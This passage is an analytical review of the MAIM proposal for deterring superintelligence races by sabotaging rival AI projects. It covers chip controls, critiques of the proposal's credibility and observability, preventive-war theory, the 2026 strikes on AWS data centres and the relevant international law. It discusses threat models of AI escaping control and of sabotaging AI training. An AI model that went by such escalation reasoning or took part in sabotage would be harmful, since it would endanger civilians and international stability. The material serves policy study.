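Transparency would address the weakness in the claim about visibility. If rivals could inspect each other's facilities, they could tell a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs chatbots, and would be less likely to attack the wrong one. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations. Human inspectors might leave with commercial or military secrets, so the paper suggests AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the rules. That technology was speculative when the paper appeared.

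The threat of sabotage is supposed to give governments a reason to accept inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to cooperation and think early informal understandings could grow into agreements that states verify and enforce. MIRI's draft treaty starts with an agreement and uses force to uphold it. In Hendrycks and Khoja's approach the threat comes before the agreement, so states would be relying on spies in the early years, when the risk of a mistake is greatest.

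Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, also advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks said in the interview that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years, hurt American competitiveness and make the situation less stable. The same strategy calls for guarding finished models like classified intelligence, so it needs the selective security that Barnett and Scher described. Companies are unlikely to tell their shareholders that their security keeps out terrorists but not Chinese intelligence.

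### Where chip controls fit

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with competitiveness and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading and includes export controls. According to an appendix, the strategy is meant to influence what superpowers intend to do and limit what rogue actors are able to do. A terrorist group has no giant data centre to threaten, so the only way to stop it is to keep it from getting the means. Superpowers already have the means or can build them, but they also have a great deal to lose, so threats can influence their intentions.

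In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks used "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and anyone too reckless to care about self-preservation. AI chips cost $30,000 or more each, he said, so governments should know where they are and not sell them to such people. He thought the United States and China could coordinate on this, since neither gains if terrorists acquire the means to make a pandemic. Frazier asked whether China might let some group in the Middle East have advanced AI to draw the United States into a conflict. Hendrycks thought this would be imprudent because dangerous capabilities tend to come together, so China could not easily hand over one without the others.

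The paper's chip policy is mostly consistent with this. The Time article compares chips to uranium and asks for close tracking of where they go, built-in limits on what they can do, and power for federal agencies to shut down illicit trade. The paper also urges China to safeguard its own chips. That advice would be odd in a plan to deprive China of compute, but it makes sense if both governments are trying to keep chips from others.

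Some of the text, however, suggests that the export controls target China. In the paper's example of chip smuggling, the chips end up in China, which the deterrence chapter treats as a rival superpower rather than a rogue actor. The Time article opens by presenting DeepSeek's R1 model as a warning to the United States, then calls for stronger export controls to keep compute from "dangerous people", which a reader could easily take to mean the people at DeepSeek.

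The American controls that the paper proposed strengthening were already aimed at China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as a way to strangle China's supply of compute while American industrial policy widens the gap. Stricter enforcement would therefore affect Chinese companies first, whatever its purpose. But nonproliferation in the paper's sense is a different aim from limiting Chinese computing power. If Tencent receives 10,000 H200s under licence and keeps them in a known building, away from terrorists, the first aim has been met and the second has been set back.

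China appears as a competitor in the paper's chip policy, under the third heading. Hendrycks said that the two countries were roughly level in models and data, that China was somewhat ahead in energy, and that chips were America's main advantage. He worried most about losing that advantage through an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, and said many forecasters put the chance of an invasion within the decade at 20 percent or more. He and his co-authors propose making more chips at home or in allied countries, which would protect America's supply without cutting off China's.

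Chip controls also support deterrence while it is in operation. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a well-understood escalation ladder is of little use if reckless regimes or extremists obtain large numbers of AI chips, because threats work only on people who respond to them. Measures against smuggling keep the decisions in the hands of more responsible states. If the controls failed and let such groups obtain the chips, MAIM would become less reliable, so that failure would be a weak reason to escalate.

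In the paper, the trigger for attacking a data centre is a rival's bid for dominance, not the failure of export controls, and this holds whether the rival smuggled its chips, rented them or made them itself. *Against racing to AGI* correctly describes kinetic attack as a last resort in this scheme. Covert sabotage and overt cyberattack come before it. Hendrycks and Khoja add demands for transparency and negotiation, after which states could "justifiably consider sober next steps" against a rival that refused and hardened its project. Neither list of earlier steps includes export controls.

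By the paper's logic, successful export controls could also lead to an attack. If Washington kept China well short of compute, the American lead would grow, and Beijing might eventually conclude that the United States was close to superintelligence and that China could not catch up. China would then have the strongest motive for sabotage that the paper describes. Hendrycks and Khoja see this danger for Russia, which might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

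### How summaries merged the two

News coverage soon stopped distinguishing chip security from deterrence. AI News, under a heading about deterrence through MAIM, listed restrictions on high-end chips between cyber-defence and the capability to disable foreign AGI projects. All Global News' *Eric Schmidt on AGI* reported the proposal to limit "adversaries'" access to advanced chips directly after the proposal to expand cyberattacks on other countries' threatening projects. Most readers would take "adversaries" to mean China, so the two policies appear to have the same target, and it is natural to read the chip limits as a first step and the cyberattacks as the next.

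The Center for AI Safety's newsletter treats deterrence as a matter between states. It calls on governments to track chips and prevent smuggling to keep AI capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Time article says the United States must advance on nonproliferation and competitiveness "simultaneously" with deterrence, so the three are not steps in a sequence.

Barnett and Scher's ladder of sabotage extends to chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja also count the supply chain among the weaknesses that make AI projects easy to stop, since powerful states could block it for months or years. Export controls block a rival's supply of chips too, but legally and without breaking anything. If supply counts as a target of sabotage, officials in Beijing could reasonably see the controls in force since 2022 as sabotage that Washington has already begun.

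## 2025 to early 2026: the dispute over credibility and stability

RAND published a critique of MAIM on 13 March 2025, the same month the proposal appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that Washington or Beijing could carry out the threat, and feared that both would be less safe if they tried to rely on it. Other critics followed, and in September Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them as a group. Most of the critics accept that a race to superintelligence could lead to conflict, but doubt that a standing threat of sabotage would make conflict less likely.

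### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat deters only if the government receiving it believes the other side could and would carry it out. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay that restates the RAND argument, Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

That is a serious obstacle for a government that wants to cripple a rival's whole AI industry. Under MAIM, the attacker only has to disable the project that threatens to produce a superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest projects are poorly protected. But Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers could shift training to other facilities, rebuild what they lost, or spread the work over many sites from the start. An attacker would have to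 account for every cluster large enough to take over the work, so the RAND objection gets stronger as a country builds more of them.

Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, think the attacker's fear of retaliation is a bigger problem. The first Trump administration declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. A missile attack would be even more dangerous. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the dispute (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney adds that the United States apparently could not tell that China's long-range missiles carried conventional warheads.

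Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would begin with mild interference, to show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. They also cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation, but as evidence that vague threats can work. No rival has taken down the US power grid by cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The example also supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument, because if fear of a nuclear response protects the grid, it may protect data centres too, especially any that the American military comes to depend on.

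Timing makes the threat harder to carry out. The RAND critics expect that a state that already had superintelligence could use it to block a strike. Its rival would therefore have to attack early, when it had the least evidence that an attack was necessary.

### Whether a rival would race anyway

Even a believable threat may fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues argue that a government loses essentially as much by halting its own AI programme as by having rivals sabotage it, since it loses the programme either way. Suppose *V* is again the value of dominance, *p* the chance of finishing before sabotage, and *L* the loss from no longer having the programme. A government that halts loses *L* for certain. One that races loses *L* only if sabotage succeeds and otherwise gains *V*, so racing is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero.

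That argument proves too much, because the two losses are not really equal. A government that halts keeps its chips and can use them for other work, whereas an attack may destroy them and lead to further fighting. Let *D* stand for that extra damage, and *B* for whatever the government gains by halting, such as a matching halt by its rival. Racing then pays only if

*p*(*V* + *L*) > (1 − *p*)*D* + *B*.

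If a rival has a 10 percent chance of success and nothing to gain by halting, *D* would have to be more than a ninth of *V* + *L* to deter it. If the prize is permanent world dominance, the loss of a few data centres is far below that threshold.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a rival. The essay gives its author's views rather than the institute's, and Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the same arguments to David Abecassis, who later helped to write MIRI's draft agreement. According to the essay, sabotage mostly delays a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In two series of tabletop exercises about advanced AI, American and Chinese players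 often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides carried on more slowly. The author had yet to see sabotage of any kind halt AI development in such an exercise, though he acknowledged that the sample was small.

If sabotage can only delay an AI project, the attacker has to raise *D* by threatening things other than the project. The last step on MAIM's escalation ladder is wider hostilities. *Refining MAIM* treats that step as a move from denial to punishment, which brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

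Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. Such a government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, above all the intelligence recursion, might steer it towards safer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with verification, which is a more modest aim than a lasting stalemate. They still expect deterrence to work, because they doubt that any state that foresaw the response would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences.

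Their case would be stronger if it relied more on *B*. A government has much better reason to halt if its rival will halt too, and Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, calls MAIM a compelling framework but doubts that either government could follow the other's progress well enough to know when to act. He argues that outsiders can count chips and data centres, but that better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, although the United States had probably been watching Chinese AI closely for about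 a decade. Work on advanced AI is also spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, with more in Europe. Chinese laboratories are harder for foreign spies to penetrate, though several publish their models.

Arnold describes two errors American agencies might make. They might miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence unopposed, or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. Chip controls make the second error more likely because a Chinese company that cannot count on next year's licences has good reason to buy more chips than it needs now. A stockpile bought out of caution looks much like one meant for one enormous training run.

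False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 large Chinese AI projects were real bids for superintelligence, and that American analysts correctly flagged 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest. They would raise about 14 alarms, and nine or ten would be false. More spying might reduce these errors, but Arnold notes that information about how close a rival is to superintelligence can also help the spying country catch up. Each government would also have an incentive to spread false information understating its own progress.

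He also fears a spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it expects an attack. The RAND critics similarly warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The pressure to strike first ought to be weaker than in a nuclear crisis, however. A nuclear first strike aims at the other side's weapons, so a government that waits may lose the means to respond. An attack on data centres leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, and the victim can use them to disable the attacker's AI projects in return. Striking first therefore gains less, at least until one side's AI is good enough to prevent retaliation.

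Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without a shared understanding, frightened governments would attack early and on poor information. In their view, MAIM would add a known escalation ladder, regular talks and eventually inspections. They consider early work on verification promising.

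MAIM did not create the fear. But a government that adopted the doctrine would prepare the means of attack, write the plans and train its officials to watch for a bid for dominance. These preparations would make a mistaken attack easier to order.

### Where the threshold would be

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could tell which step warranted a response. The leading country could exploit this by advancing in steps too small to justify one, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

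Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a label like AGI would be too vague a threshold, and they use the intelligence recursion instead. *Refining MAIM* objects that this delays the response until the last possible moment. MAIM would allow AI that writes software by itself, and the same AI could soon be doing AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it considerably after training, so a foreign government has even less chance of knowing in advance. If the recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would have no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take at least months, and say that if it proved too fast, inspections would let states agree on earlier limits.

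They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. Laws constrain behaviour even when they use words such as "reasonable". Tax law is far more detailed but, in their view, particularly fragile. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire.

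These examples show that vague limits can restrain the side that might cross them, but they are less useful for working out how the other side should decide whether to attack. A court interprets "reasonable" after the event, with evidence from both parties, and a NATO commander can see the jet on radar. A government considering an attack on a data centre would have to judge from outside what the computers were doing.

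Inspections might solve this, but *Refining MAIM* argues that the plan for getting them is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspectors, but a government can only make a useful threat if it can tell when a rival has crossed a line, and it needs inspectors to tell. It could instead threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival gave in, which the essay describes as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and deliberately ambiguous limits, then clarify those limits through talks. That could work if spies can see enough to make the early threats believable, but Arnold disputes that they can.

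*Refining MAIM* proposes moving the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Governments can monitor both more easily than a model's abilities. The drawback is that such a line would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, and some of its benefits would be lost.

A line on compute would also tie the trigger for an attack much more closely to export controls. Under MAIM, China can own any number of chips as long as it does not use them to bid for dominance. Under a compute line, a large enough cluster would itself be a violation, and smuggled chips could help to build it. The essay already mentions the two policies together, in a question about why governments do not yet use threats or sabotage, "beyond export controls", to stop AI progress. But a line that applied equally to everyone would restrict American companies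 first, because they have the most chips.

### The nuclear comparison

Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of mutual assured destruction to seven conditions. Each side can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and identify who launched it. Enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, and enough of those would reach their targets. The weapons are unlikely to escape human control, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that AI sabotage lacks a clear line for what counts as an attack, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and may also lack the other three conditions.

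Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side being able to retaliate even if it was struck first. Under MAIM, the expected response to a rival's progress is to attack early.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that they drew the parallel with MAD to explain MAIM, and that the case for MAIM depends on the particular features of AI. They consider it unfair to judge MAIM as a system of retaliation, since the attack comes before the rival finishes its project. They liken it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAD worked even when its assumptions did not fully hold.

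This deals with some of the seven conditions, because a ruined training run is a setback even if the owner never learns who ruined it. But if MAIM resembles the campaign against Iran, the decades without nuclear war are not evidence that it would keep the peace. Unlike Iran, China has a comparable way to attack American projects.

### Attacks to keep a monopoly

MAIM assumes that the country falling behind will attack the leader. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash from May 2025, suggests that the leader may be the greater danger. It examines whether continued rapid progress towards AGI could tempt states to go to war. It sets out a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applies it to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms,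 but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

Their work belongs to a long literature on preventive war, including James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist explanations for war". In Fearon's account, a rising state cannot reliably promise not to exploit its future strength. A declining state may therefore fight now, even though a peaceful bargain would leave both better off if the promise could be trusted. It has more reason to fight when it expects a large shift in power and is confident the shift is coming, and less when fighting would bring heavy losses or is unlikely to stop the shift.

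That theory suggests why a monopolist might be more likely to attack. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, while a state without it would have to act on a forecast that its rival's project would succeed and prove decisive. The monopolist might also expect its AI to help it fight or to protect it from retaliation. It would have less reason to attack if it expected to stay far ahead anyway.

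The finding matters for chip controls because Washington uses them to preserve a lead. If American companies reached AGI first and China was close behind, with chips it had smuggled, rented or made itself, the US government would be in the position that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely to lead to an attack. MAIM deals much more with the period before anyone has a superintelligence.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still rates the probability of war as low, but it compares "preventive attacks" rather than preventive wars. A limited preventive strike may not start a war if the victim retaliates only mildly or not at all. States could therefore attack each other's data centres even if the probability of war is low.

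### How much depends on belief

A government will risk war over AI only if its leaders think AI could be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people see training a model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as unacceptable. They also suspect that leaders would need to be very confident of the danger before acting, and might never be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that policymakers with no experience of such technology may dismiss it as science fiction. They would then be unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seemed harmless, but for the same reason they might also underestimate the risk of AI escaping control.

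Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little persuading, because it is already their job to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. They assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. They also expect the public view of what is acceptable to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

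They also dispute who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the bid for dominance and call sabotage self-defence. They think governments will find it easy to justify once national security experts understand the danger. For that to happen, allies and neutral states would have to agree that the rival's project was a bid for dominance, and most of the evidence would come from the attacker's own spies.

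In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reads the RAND research on preventive attack as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Spreading that belief could therefore increase the danger. Clark thinks this traps people who work on AI policy, who must either explain to policymakers how much AI could change the world or mostly avoid the subject.

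A RAND exercise offers some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and players in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their choices. Still, the belief that MAIM relies on for deterrence also made participants impatient with procedures that might catch a mistake.

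Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of hype among technologists. A reader on the forum LessWrong who promoted *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the strategy, praised its candour but complained that the paper kept describing what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Wildeford and Delaney also found it unclear whether the authors were predicting sabotage or recommending it. If officials prepare for sabotage because experts call it inevitable, the prediction becomes more accurate, but the original argument for it is no stronger.

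### One estimate of the odds

Delaney assigns probabilities to the steps of the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he estimates a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it does, he estimates a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives a probability of about 25 percent that MAIM works as described.

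The same figures imply a 42 percent chance of effective Chinese interference, and a 17 percent chance that this happens and the United States refuses to back down. Refusal could lead to war, or just to more work in better-protected data centres. These numbers are one analyst's guesses. Lowering each of Delaney's three estimates by ten percentage points reduces the 25 percent to 15, while raising each by ten increases it to 39. His estimates do not contradict Burdette and Demelash, because he counts cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, which may never lead to war. He also thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

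### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative based on a different forecast, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and unevenly across fields. Many of its advantages would take years to arrive, because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must produce goods. No single moment would then allow one country to dominate the rest. He worries more about a series of smaller crises, such as a terrorist using AI to create a pathogen, or a model causing harm without anyone's instruction.

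His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also collect as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society and AI industry harder to damage. Companies and the government would disperse, conceal and defend data centres and build spare capacity. The country would also keep enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

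MAIM depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable, so its advice on security is nearly the opposite of Mazarr's. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. That fear applies to the concealed data centres in Mazarr's plan, which make it harder for each side to check that the other is keeping its promises. It does not apply to spare capacity, which protects a programme without hiding it.

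*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. Mueller co-wrote RAND's first critique. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing the first blow and responding afterwards, so a government does not have to launch its missiles on a warning that may be false. The strategy would make the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. Frelinger and Mueller blame the all-out race on the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

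China could make its AI industry resilient too. An American government whose chip controls had failed would then have less to gain from attacking, because China could keep developing AI despite the damage. Resilience is therefore a poor strategy for anyone who thinks a rival's superintelligence must be stopped whatever the consequences, but it suits a government that can accept a rival close behind it, as Mazarr thinks Washington could.

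Resilience makes an attack less useful. Washington could also try to weaken the motive for attacking by reassuring governments that fear American dominance. This restraint would involve public commitments and limits on how it uses its most powerful systems. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove the concern, because the two countries trust each other too little.

Any such promise also runs into Fearon's problem. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that an agreement holds only if breaking it is punished, which other countries usually do by ostracising the offender. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore them. In his review of the dispute, Delaney considers having the United States write the promise into the instructions that govern its AI models. The models would have to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to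 build a successor without the same rule. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to bind itself this way. Beijing would also need a way to check that the models in use followed the published rule.

Cooperation may be easier where both governments face the same danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that accumulating risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The two governments would still disagree over China's own supply of chips. Washington could promise not to attack Chinese data centres and still keep its export controls, but the promise would reassure Beijing less if Washington also said it wanted the largest possible lead.

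## March 2026: data centres struck in wartime, and what the law permits

The dispute over MAIM was about attacks that no government had yet carried out. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, including some that host American bases. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

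### What stopped working, and for how long

AWS divides its data centres into regions, and each region into at least three "availability zones", far enough apart for one to keep running if another floods or loses power. This works as long as the zones fail one at a time. In the UAE the drones crippled two of the three at once, so the usual backup failed, as Abuwasel explained in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026). Payment companies, three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages.

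Two days after the attack, Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world. AWS correctly expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again in late March, as Arab News reported in *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes a further strike at the start of April. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

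On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work continued on the other two UAE zones and that AWS would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or whatever data they could still copy. The attacks therefore closed a cloud region for months but did not stop most of the businesses that had relied on it.

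### What Iran said, and the uncertainty over Bahrain

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis written that month, finds it unclear how a drone strike could identify anything. State media also said the Guards attacked because the US military was using AI systems hosted by AWS, including Anthropic's Claude. Several news organisations had reported that American forces used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

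Nobody outside the companies and governments concerned knows whether any of that work ran in the Gulf. Just Security thinks it unlikely that the sites stored American military data, because US rules generally require contractors to keep such data in the United States or on American bases. It finds it more plausible that the sites helped run AI for operations nearby, because distance slows a system's response, but it found no public evidence of that either.

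RUSI judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the war. The Guards published a list of 29 technology targets, which included sites owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list supports that view, since it suggests that Iran chose buildings more by their owners' nationality than by evidence about what each one did.

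Accounts of the first Bahrain attack conflict. AWS said a drone had struck close to its facility, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris, but Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had hit the site deliberately. Just Security leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. The intended target matters legally because, if Iran was aiming at something else, the legal question is whether the damage to Amazon was excessive, and Amazon's own military role has little bearing on that.

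Later attacks were less ambiguous. Iran claimed responsibility for a missile strike on the Bahrain site on 21 July and justified it by citing Amazon's cloud services for US military intelligence, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026). Goldman dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, which conflicts with AWS's statements from March. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, one of them Iranian.

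### How far the attacks resemble the proposals

Supporters of MAIM expect an attack on a data centre to begin a confrontation between countries at peace, but Iran attacked Amazon's data centres on the second day of a war. Iran objected to AI that American forces were said to be using already, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI that does not exist yet. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a model, and it had no AI project of its own that could have overtaken Amazon's customers. The attacks show that a government will bomb commercial data centres in wartime, but they are poor evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do in peacetime to slow a rival.

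A closer parallel came on 6 April, when a bomb in Tehran destroyed the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school. In an open letter, the university's president blamed the United States and Israel and called the centre civilian infrastructure (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Hearst (2026) reports in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* that the centre's staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian. Asma Abdi, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told Hearst that bombing was now destroying whatever technology sanctions had failed to curb.

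If Abdi is right, this was an attack after export controls failed. But she inferred the motive from the pattern of targets, which also fits a more ordinary military motive. *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (Arab Times, 2026) noted that several countries had sanctioned Sharif over alleged work for Iran's armed forces and ballistic missile programme. A planner who believed those allegations could have chosen the building for its supposed military work, much as Iran said it had chosen Amazon's. A university cut off from foreign chips also lacked the means to build a superintelligence.

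### When a data centre is a lawful target

An attack on a data centre must comply with two bodies of law. The first governs whether a state may use force against another. The second, the law of armed conflict, governs how states fight once a conflict exists, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security covers only the second.

Under that law, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and nobody may attack a civilian object. The accepted definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the definition binds them as customary law. An object meets the definition if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage.

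To be a lawful target, a data centre must itself contribute to military action. Amazon's share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract would not make every Amazon data centre a target. A site meets this part of the test if it processes intelligence or runs military AI, or is almost certain to do so in future, but not if it holds only personnel files on the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers. Just Security considers this part of the test fairly easy to meet.

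The requirement of a definite advantage is stricter because it rules out merely hypothetical gains. An attacker can still gain a definite advantage when copies of the data exist elsewhere, but a smaller one. A data centre that is training or updating a military AI system can be a target, but Just Security adds that having trained such a system before its deployment is not enough, so the site must still be in military use or due to return to it. Once a model is finished, its owner can copy it to other computers, and a late attacker would have to look for the machines that run it.

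An attacker in doubt must treat an object as civilian. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the information they have indicates that it is a military objective. The law does not require certainty, but an attacker must decide whether the object is a military objective before firing, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what it was for. If RUSI is right about how little Iran knew, this is the weakest point in Iran's case. Other attackers would face the same difficulty because, as RUSI also notes, cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where they run each client's work, and they can move that work between regions.

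Even a military objective may not be attacked if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree over how to apply this rule to a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. If one server in twenty does military work, the United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective. An attacker who could not hit one part without damaging the rest could then ignore damage to the other nineteen servers when weighing civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count those servers as civilian property. It would also expect the attacker to consider less destructive means, such as a cyber operation that cut off only the military users.

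The attacker must also consider foreseeable harm outside the building. If a hospital loses its records and patients die, those deaths count. If people in Dubai cannot open their banking apps, that is an inconvenience and does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled how to treat the cases in between, including the loss of a system's functions without physical harm. They also disagree on whether data is an "object", so the customer data that Amazon permanently lost in September may or may not count.

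Before any attack, governments must also take feasible steps to keep military work separate from civilian systems, as South Korea did by building a dedicated defence data centre. Israel says commercial clouds offer processing power it could not get from state-owned data centres alone. AI developers make this separation harder when they serve the public and the armed forces from the same clusters.

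Just Security does not decide whether the March attacks were lawful, because the facts about the sites' military use are not public. The strikes were unlawful if the sites were doing no military work and were not almost certain to do any. Abuwasel thinks Amazon has little hope of compensation from Iran whether or not the strikes were lawful. He cites a 1923 tribunal ruling on telegraph cables that the US Navy cut during the 1898 war with Spain. The cables' British owner was obliged to carry Spanish government messages, and the tribunal held that the United States owed the owner nothing.

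### When a state may use force at all

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, though it will not do so against China, Russia or the United States, because each has a veto. A state may also defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

Some lawyers read those words literally and say a state may use force only once an attack has begun. Many governments accept that a state may act slightly earlier, when an attack is imminent. They usually cite the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United States has argued since 2002 for a looser standard, under which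 a state may act at its last good opportunity to stop an attack, even if the attack is still some time away.

States have generally refused to go further than that. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. In 2004 a panel of former statesmen and officials advised the UN that a state facing a non-imminent threat should take its case to the Council.

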